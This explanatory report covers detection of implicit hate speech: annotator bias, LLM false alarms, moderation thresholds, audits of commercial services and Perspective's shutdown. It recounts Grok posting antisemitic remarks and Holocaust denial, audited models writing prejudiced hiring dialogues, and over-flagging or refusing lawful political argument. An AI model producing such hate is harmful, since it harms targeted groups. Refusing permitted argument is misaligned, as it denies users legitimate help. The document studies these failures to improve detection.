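Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans how racist and how offensive they found 15 posts. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people without vulgar words, which makes the results directly relevant to implicit hate. One only asked why there is no white history month. Participants also answered questions about their attitudes. The table shows how strongly some of these attitudes correlated with rating the five posts as racist.

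| Attitude of the annotator | Correlation |
|---|---:|
| Belief that hate speech does harm | +0.53 |
| Altruism | +0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.47 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |

The last row uses a standard questionnaire about denying racial inequality and resenting minorities. A correlation of −0.57 means these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings. Participants' race mattered much less. On a five-point scale, Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 on average and white participants at 3.59, and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

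Sap and colleagues then had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters per post. People with stronger racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. The researchers asked for personal opinions in both studies, so giving raters a fixed rule might narrow the gaps between them.

In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, annotators further to the right applied the hate speech label slightly more often, so conservatives do not always flag less. The most likely explanation is that people more readily notice hostility towards their own side, and election posts attack both sides. Ethnicity also matters in some datasets. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tested several collections of toxicity and hate speech labels and found that annotators' ethnicity and gender were consistent sources of polarized ratings.

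Someone choosing a dataset usually can't check for these effects. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half of them (78) report nothing about who the annotators were, and only three report their political leanings. Forty-eight datasets settle disagreements by simple majority, which tends to erase a minority's view. If each post gets three random annotators from a pool that is 13% Black, as in Sap's larger study, Black annotators are the majority for only about 5% of posts. Another nine discard disputed texts, which probably removes a good deal of implicit hate and makes detectors look better than they are.

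### Should a filter flag soft hate at all?

Even with better labels, people would still disagree about what a filter should do with soft hate. Those who want to detect it argue that its effect on readers matters more than its tone. Su and colleagues describe it as making hostility "sound like common sense". Many readers who are put off by an open insult can be persuaded by an argument about public safety that [group] should be excluded.

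Supporters can cite the experiments in which animal and water metaphors increased support for restricting immigration, though the results were mixed. Tonneau and colleagues also review research linking online hate to worse mental health and to attacks on refugees in Germany, but that research is about hate in general. Su and colleagues used language models to estimate how persuasive their arguments were, and they acknowledge that this doesn't measure human thinking directly. An experiment in which people read soft hate and then gave their views on [group] would be much better evidence.

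Opponents argue that flagging soft hate would suppress lawful argument about migration, religion or gender. Soft hate, as Su and colleagues define it, avoids explicit policy violations, so a platform that removed it would punish people who had followed its published rules. Opponents can also cite definitions of hate speech that exclude criticism of religious doctrine or immigration policy, and the fact that SoftHateBench's annotators found no hostile position in 36% of its most indirect texts.

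*Enhancing LLM-based Hatred and Toxicity Detection with Meta-Toxic Knowledge Graph* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also warns that oversensitive LLMs limit freedom of speech. In its example, an LLM flagged a post that told readers to forget "this white nationalist mess". Supporters of detection would also want to fix such a plain error. Cases are harder when the detector is right that a text is hostile but the argument may still deserve protection.

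A workable rule could depend on what the text claims about people. An argument for admitting fewer migrants because housing is short is about policy, but an argument that [group] make towns unsafe is about a group's character. A writer can also criticise a religious teaching without calling believers untrustworthy, or debate who may enter a women's race without calling anyone a threat. ElSherief and colleagues draw a similar line when they count a call to end all non-white immigration as an implicit threat.

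Some writers will argue for a policy to insinuate something about a group, and no rule will catch all of them without also catching sincere arguments. The free-speech objection is stronger when a platform deletes someone's post than when a chatbot words an argument differently, because the chatbot's user can still publish whatever they like. But a chatbot that refused to help with any speech in favour of lower immigration would be taking a political side.

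### LLMs that flag harmless mentions of a group

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested in *Don't Go To Extremes* whether LLMs mistake harmless mentions of a group for hate. They gave three models statements without profanity, half of them hateful, and tried five prompt formats. The table shows results for a prompt that asked whether a statement was hateful and whom it targeted. Because the two classes were the same size, the false positive rate is roughly recall × (1 / precision − 1).

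| Model | Recall, Latent Hatred | False positive rate, Latent Hatred | Recall, ToxiGen | False positive rate, ToxiGen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 84% | 56% | 93% | 6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81% | 53% | 95% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 22% | 92% | 0% |

Llama 2 and Mixtral flagged more than half of the harmless tweets in Latent Hatred. The researchers attribute these false alarms to tweets that combine a sensitive group with a sensitive topic, such as a news headline about vandals attacking the home of Black women. ToxiGen's harmless statements rarely combine the two, so they are much easier to classify.

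The prompt's format could matter more than the model. With a multiple-choice prompt, Mixtral flagged every statement from Social Bias Frames, harmless or not, but caught only 16% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen.

The models' confidence was also a poor guide to their errors. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 usually gave their answers internal probabilities above 90%, even on Latent Hatred, where they were often wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tested how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on Latent Hatred, and the best method had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. An operator therefore couldn't have found most of the mistakes by sending low-confidence answers to a person.

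These models are now obsolete, but newer ones also over-flag. In a bachelor's thesis, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) tested two slightly newer small models on an extended version of HateCheck under seven definitions of hate speech. Llama 3 wrongly flagged between 32% and 47% of the harmless sentences, and Qwen2.5 between 21% and 32%. These rates would be lower on everyday text, because HateCheck's harmless sentences are deliberately confusing.

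Tonneau and colleagues tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.1, on a representative sample of tweets. It achieved high recall only with very low precision. This may be partly because the model was prompted to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the annotators applied Twitter's policy, which covered incitement to violence and direct attacks. Some of GPT-5.1's false alarms may therefore be implicit hate that the policy didn't cover.

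### Counter-speech, quotation, reclaimed terms and satire

Many false alarms come from texts that mention hate in order to reject it. Dragomir's results for Llama 3 show how badly a small model can handle such texts. The table gives the share of harmless sentences the model classified correctly under a basic definition of hate speech and under one that is based on Reddit's policy and includes an instruction to consider context.

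| Harmless text | Basic definition | Reddit-based definition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 3% | 34% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 13% | 33% |
| Reclaimed slur | 38% | 65% |
| Denial of a stereotype | 56% | 69% |

A better definition helped, but the model still flagged about two-thirds of the counter-speech. It often misclassified a sentence saying that calling women cockroaches is a horrible thing to do. Qwen2.5 did better with a restrictive definition that excluded criticism of hate, correctly classifying 47% of the counter-speech that quoted hate, but it also missed 183 hateful sentences, compared with 133 under the basic definition.

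This weakness matters a lot for chatbots because a good answer may have to quote abuse. For example, people ask chatbots to explain why a phrase is offensive, summarise a history of propaganda, or help reply to an abusive message.

Reclaimed terms, which are slurs that members of the targeted group use for themselves, are also hard for people to judge. Botelho and colleagues report initial agreement of only 14% on reclaimed terms and 15% on counter-speech. Asking members of the group doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examines how attitudes to reclaimed language vary within communities and how automated moderation fails to capture that variation. A chatbot belongs to no community, so it can't reclaim a slur itself, but it can edit a poem or post by someone who can. A filter that sees only the edited text can't take the author's identity into account.

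There is much less evidence about satire. HateCheck has no category for it, and ElSherief and colleagues mention satire only as a way of attacking a group. A comic monologue that ridicules a bigot may contain exactly what a sincere bigot would write. The filter should see the user's prompt, which would often show whether the text is satire, for instance by asking for a scene in a play. It should also read the answer, because a request for satire can be an excuse to get hateful text.

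### What a flag is worth when hate is rare

Suppose that one chatbot output in 1,000 is hateful, and that a filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. If p is the share of outputs that are hateful, R is recall and F is the false positive rate, then

precision = p × R / [p × R + (1 − p) × F]

Among 100,000 outputs, 100 are hateful and the filter catches 80 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 1,998. Only 80 of its 2,078 flags, about 4%, are correct.

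Further checks can improve this considerably. Suppose a slower model examines only the flagged texts, and then people examine whatever that model flags. Assume each check keeps 90% of the hateful texts it receives and 5% of the harmless ones.

| Check | Texts examined | Hateful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Precision | Share of all hate caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter | 100,000 | 80 | 1,998 | 4% | 80% |
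| Slower model | 2,078 | 72 | 100 | 42% | 72% |
| People | 172 | 65 | 5 | 93% | 65% |

Precision rises from 4% to 93%, but each check also wrongly clears some hateful texts, and none can recover the 20 that the fast filter missed. An operator who adds checks can therefore use a more sensitive fast filter.

The slower model also saves a lot of work. In their simulation, Tonneau and colleagues assumed that three people review each tweet, that each person handles 100 tweets an hour, and that an hour costs $20. Reviewing all 2,078 flagged tweets would then cost about $1,250, compared with about $100 for the 172 that remain after the slower model.

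The table's figures depend on the slower model not sharing the fast filter's weaknesses. If both tend to flag texts because they name a group, the slower model might keep half of the false alarms instead of 5%. It would then pass on 72 hateful texts and 999 harmless ones, a precision of 7%. The figures for people are probably optimistic too, since trained annotators often disagree about the kinds of texts that reach the last check.

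Real data suggest that sending the highest-scoring texts to human reviewers can still work. Tonneau and colleagues found about half of all hateful tweets among the 3.2% that detectors scored highest. Since 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, or about one in 345, roughly one in 22 in that group would be. Reviewers would still spend most of their time on harmless tweets, but they would find hate about 16 times as often as by reading at random.

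### Why a chatbot needs its own threshold

A threshold that works on social media may not suit a chatbot, partly because hate may be rarer there. With the same recall and false positive rate as before, precision would be about 10% at Twitter's rate of hate, but 0.4% if only one chatbot output in 10,000 were hateful.

Chatbot text also differs from tweets. Among the highest-scoring tweets, profanity and insults that targeted no protected group caused the most false alarms. Most chatbots swear much less, which should reduce these errors, but a threshold tuned to tweets will probably miss more of the chatbots' politely worded hate.

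The costs of mistakes differ too. If a detector gives a probability q that a text is hateful, flagging makes sense when

q > A / (A + M)

where A is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. A platform that considers deleting a harmless post as bad as leaving up a hateful one should use a threshold of 50%. A chatbot can often respond to a flag by rewriting a sentence, which costs little. If its operator considers a miss 19 times as bad as an unnecessary rewrite, the threshold should be 5%. If the chatbot instead refuses to answer, false alarms cost more and the threshold should be higher.

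This formula works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, and those in Zhang's study were not. An operator therefore has to choose the threshold by checking labelled samples of the chatbot's own output. Users see each answer within seconds, so people have to label the samples afterwards, and they should include outputs that the filter passed. Finding enough hate in a random sample takes a lot of reading. Only 706 of Tonneau and colleagues' 240,000 randomly chosen tweets were hateful.

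## Audits and incidents in deployed systems

Audits of deployed models and several public failures of xAI's chatbot Grok reflect ordinary use more closely than benchmarks do. Models have written implicit hate without being asked to, and commercial moderation services have missed a lot of similar text. Nobody outside the companies that run the models knows how often this happens in private chats.

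### What models write when nobody asks for hate

Dammu, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *They are uncultured*, had eight LLMs continue a conversation between two colleagues about a job applicant. The prompt named the colleagues' group, and one colleague mentioned the applicant's, but the prompt didn't ask for hostility. In half of the 1,920 conversations, white colleagues discussed a Black applicant. In the other half, the colleagues were Brahmins, a historically powerful Indian caste, and the applicant was a Dalit, from a group long restricted to menial work.

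The researchers looked for seven kinds of harm, such as presenting the applicant's group as incompetent, immoral or a threat to the colleagues' values. Three experts labelled 100 conversations, and GPT-4-Turbo labelled the full set. Its labels matched the experts' 76% to 93% of the time, depending on the harm. At least one harm appeared in 69% of the caste conversations and 48% of the race conversations. In the race conversations, GPT-3.5 produced no harms and GPT-4-Turbo hardly any, so the rate for the other six models was a little over 60%. GPT-3.5 did produce some harms about caste, perhaps because its safety training concentrated on prejudices that Americans discuss more than caste.

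These rates are probably much higher than in everyday use. The researchers deliberately drew attention to the applicant's group in the opening, which may lead a model to write a scene about prejudice. They also counted even the mildest level on their scale as a harm. In one conversation, a colleague worries that the applicant might have trouble communicating with a mostly white team. In others, a colleague refuses to hire anyone from the group, which is openly hostile even without a slur.

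Standard detectors found almost nothing wrong with the conversations. Perspective mostly gave scores below 0.3, the level at which its documentation recommended human review. Detoxify's scores were close to zero, and ConvoKit rated the conversations as moderately to very polite. But *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input. A conversation could run to 512 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters, so if the researchers submitted whole conversations, Perspective could have missed the worst parts for that reason alone, though the limit doesn't explain Detoxify's scores.

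Stereotypes can also be flattering. *Marked Personas* (2023) compares models' descriptions of imagined people from different groups to find the words that distinguish each group. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used more stereotypes than people who answered the same prompts. Suppose a model calls nearly every [group] woman it invents "resilient" but rarely uses the word for other women. No single description is insulting, so a filter that checks one answer at a time would miss the pattern, which appears only across many answers.

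Prejudice can also affect a model's decisions without appearing in its text. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) examines how models judge speakers of African American English. Training had reduced the models' overt prejudice against Black people, but their covert prejudice against the dialect persisted. If a model suggests a less prestigious job because of how an applicant writes, the output contains only the name of an ordinary job, which a filter would not flag. An auditor would have to submit the same application in two dialects to find the problem.

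All three studies tested models that are now obsolete. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six more recent models for its AI Index, using more than 25,000 chats to assess how well they detect and counter antisemitic and extremist content (ADL, 2026). Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* reports overall scores of 80 for Claude, 57 for ChatGPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Gemini, 31 for Llama and 21 for Grok.

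A low score doesn't necessarily mean a model wrote hateful text, since a model could also lose points for failing to challenge a user's claim. The index also covers attitudes to Zionism, and people disagree about when criticism of it is antisemitic, so the scores partly reflect the ADL's view. The chats took place between August and October 2025, according to JNS, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

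In July 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported on an ADL test in which every chatbot was worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. Good results in English may therefore not carry over to other languages.

### Grok's posts in July 2025

Grok answers users publicly on the social network X, so outsiders can see its failures. On 8 July 2025, it claimed that a woman in a screenshot was celebrating the deaths of white children in a Texas flood. It then wrote of the surname it had attributed to her: "Every damn time, as they say." According to PolitiFact, the phrase comes from an antisemitic meme that people post in response to Jewish surnames. WIRED's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) reports that neo-Nazis have used the phrase to harass Jewish people.

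CBS News reports that when several users asked Grok to explain, it replied that people with such surnames kept appearing in extreme left-wing activism. When another user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok named Adolf Hitler and said he would "handle it decisively". By then the hostility was hardly coded, and Grok also called itself "MechaHitler". It had misidentified the woman, and it kept making antisemitic comments after admitting the mistake.

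A word list doesn't work for the surname remark, because an entry for "every damn time" would also flag complaints about printers and late buses. A filter needs both the code's meaning and the surname to recognise the post as antisemitic, so it may need the rest of the thread.

Grok's explanation suggests that the underlying model could already decode the phrase. If so, the same model, used as an LLM judge and shown the whole thread, might have stopped the post. The evidence is limited because the users' questions pointed to the surname, whereas a judge would have to notice the remark on its own.

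Several explanations for the posts followed:

- NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) points to a line that xAI had added to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its replies. It told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed it on the day of the posts.
- Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote on 9 July that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.
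- xAI later blamed a code update that had reintroduced old instructions for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes three of them. They told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human.
- On 12 July, Musk complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative.

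xAI said that it had found the three instructions through ablations, which means changing or removing parts of a system to see how its behaviour changes. Its account is plausible, since a bot that copies the tone of a thread will become hostile in a hostile thread. But an instruction about tone doesn't teach a model what the surname phrase means. Grok must have learned the code in training or picked it up from posts it was reading. Several users said that it seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts, which would fit the second possibility.

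Musk's complaint about the foundation model fits the first, but xAI said in its apology that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted in KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025).

xAI stopped Grok's text replies that day and deleted many of the posts. It later removed the old instructions, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. Much less is known about output filters. On 8 July, xAI said that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which sounds like a check on finished replies. The statement didn't explain how the check worked, whether an earlier one had failed, or whether it covered implied hostility. xAI didn't respond to NPR's request for comment.

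### Later incidents with Grok

In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", as Jamaica Gleaner's *France moves against Musk's Grok chatbot after Holocaust denial claims* (2025) reports. The wording resembles a technical note and contains no insult. Detecting it as hate would require knowing that the claim is false and that Holocaust deniers commonly make it. The claim would fit best under stereotypes and misinformation in the *Latent Hatred* typology.

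DW reported that Grok later corrected itself and cited evidence that the gas chambers had killed more than a million people. The model could produce the right facts, at least after people had objected. A second check of historical claims against reliable sources might have caught the post, even if a hate classifier had passed it.

A later and much cruder failure came in March 2026, when X users began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments. Sky News' *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026) describes posts that attacked Islam and Hinduism with profanities, and others that falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 fans died. An X executive told British MPs that the company had acted on the posts and that its engineers were investigating.

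Grok wrote in one reply that the Hillsborough post wasn't hate speech under UK law because football fans aren't a protected group. Many definitions of hate speech would exclude the post for the same reason, though it still humiliates the victims. That argument doesn't apply to the posts about Islam and Hinduism, since religion is a protected characteristic.

The March posts included profanity next to the name of a religion, which even a simple program can find. Either the check xAI announced in July 2025 was no longer in place, or it failed on explicit hate, or xAI allowed such language when users requested it. None of these suggests that the check would reliably catch a coded remark about a surname. LBC reported that many posts had disappeared, but that nobody had announced a change in how Grok handles requests to be vulgar.

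### Error rates of commercial moderation services

Companies that don't build their own filter can send text to a moderation service, which returns scores. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five such services between March and August 2024, using about five million queries. The table shows results on three datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. "Missed" is the share of hateful texts the service failed to flag, and "false alarms" is the share of harmless texts it flagged.

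| Service | ToxiGen: missed | ToxiGen: false alarms | Social Bias Frames: missed | Social Bias Frames: false alarms | Civil Comments: missed | Civil Comments: false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon Comprehend | 52% | 7% | 25% | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| Google Natural Language | 36% | 39% | 22% | 50% | 2% | 58% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 64% | 16% | 42% | 32% | 28% | 20% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 33% or 54% | 6% | 53% | 9% | 26% | 17% |
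| Perspective | 75% | 1% | 55% | 22% | 21% | 3% |

ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames contain a lot of implicit hate, while Civil Comments contains longer and more explicit comments. Every service missed more hate in the first two datasets than in Civil Comments. Google's service missed relatively little, but only because it flagged so much text overall, including more than half of the harmless texts in Civil Comments.

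OpenAI's row has two figures because the published ones don't agree. The paper gives a miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen, but also an accuracy of 70.3% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts,

miss rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy) − false positive rate = 2 × 0.297 − 0.056 = 53.8%

The same formula reproduces the other four services' miss rates on ToxiGen almost exactly, so 54% is more likely to be right. In that case OpenAI's service missed about as much as Amazon's.

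Thresholds explain part of these failures. Perspective missed three-quarters of ToxiGen's hateful statements, but its AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored a hateful statement above a harmless one. An operator could have caught many more hateful statements by lowering the threshold, though this would also have flagged more harmless ones. Google's AUC was only 0.65, so changing the threshold would have helped much less.

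A vendor's own test results can be a poor guide to performance on implicit hate. Jigsaw, the Google unit that develops Perspective, reported AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own test data. Hartmann and colleagues found an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw also published, but 0.74 on Social Bias Frames. Buyers should ask for results on data that the vendor didn't create.

Each service's performance also varied by target group. The next table shows the groups for which each service did worst and best on ToxiGen. The scores are a version of AUC in which half of the test texts concern one group and the other half come from the whole dataset.

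| Service | Worst group | AUC | Best group | AUC |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Amazon Comprehend | Black people | 0.68 | Women | 0.86 |
| Google Natural Language | Disabled people | 0.41 | Women | 0.76 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | LGBTQIA+ people | 0.49 | Women | 0.71 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Women | 0.82 | Disabled people | 0.93 |
| Perspective | Latino people | 0.72 | Women | 0.90 |

Microsoft's scores were no better than guessing for text about LGBTQIA+ people, and Google's were worse than guessing for text about disabled people. Google's service also flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Such a filter would make it nearly impossible for a chatbot to discuss Judaism.

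To test whether group names caused the errors, the researchers replaced a majority group's name with a minority group's in otherwise identical sentences. Most minority names raised the score. "Gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, which can easily push a harmless sentence over the threshold. Fasching and Lelkes found that the scores of their template sentences similarly depended on the group named.

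The researchers also masked words and measured the change in score to estimate how much each word contributed to wrong verdicts. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" made services more likely to pass hateful text. This is a serious weakness for a chatbot filter, because chatbots tend to use pleasant words even when the implied message is hostile.

Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. They attributed 19% to 28% of each service's misses to implicit hate, and another 8% to 15% to indirect or unusual names for the target. But they judged 7% to 12% of the misses harmless and were unsure about another 12% to 18%, so the true miss rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the first table.

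All these figures are more than two years old, and companies can change their services without notice. OpenAI has since released omni-moderation, and the Amazon and Microsoft services in the audit are different products from Bedrock Guardrails and Azure AI Content Safety. Someone would need to repeat the audit on the newer products to learn whether they are better.

### The end of Perspective

Google's Perspective service is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

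The closure affects AI developers as well as websites. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data.

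Using the same tool to filter training data and test the finished model can hide the tool's mistakes. Suppose a developer removes every training text that Perspective flags, then uses Perspective to score the model's output. Perspective misses politely worded hostility in the training data, the model learns from it, and Perspective misses it again in the output. The model's toxicity score falls, even though the model may produce as much implicit hate as before.

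Perspective API scores from different years were never safely comparable, because Jigsaw retrained the service without publishing a full record of changes. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing models, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a widely used toxicity benchmark. A model could therefore appear to improve because the scoring had changed.

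After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun such tests. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* includes Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study its errors. They can't use those scores to compare a new model with an old one, because the new model's output won't have a Perspective score. Developers who want comparable results should save their models' outputs so they can score old and new outputs with the same tool.

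### Estimating how often it happens

None of these audits can show how often chatbots write implicit hate in private use. Dammu and colleagues' 69% applies only to conversations that began with their caste prompts. The ADL chose its topics because they were likely to cause problems. Grok's posts became news because anyone could read them. A similar remark in a private chat reaches one person, who may not recognise the coded language or report it.

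Even a large random sample of answers might contain no implicit hate. If one answer in 100,000 were implicitly hateful, a sample of 25,000 would have a 78% chance of containing none (0.99999^25,000 ≈ 0.78). At that rate, a service that produced a billion answers would produce about 10,000 implicitly hateful ones.

Companies can search their own logs, but the number of hateful answers they find depends on the detector. If its recall were about 25%, as Perspective's was on ToxiGen, it would miss roughly 300 hateful answers for every 100 it found. The same problem affects published safety results that rely on a detector, such as OpenAI's estimate of how much toxic text GPT-4 produced.

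System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, could provide better evidence if they scored implicit and explicit hate separately. The choice of prompts matters as much, because a model can score well on open requests for abuse by refusing them, as GPT-5 nano did when researchers repeated HateBench. Ordinary tasks, such as writing a conversation about a job applicant, would better show what the model writes when it has no reason to refuse.
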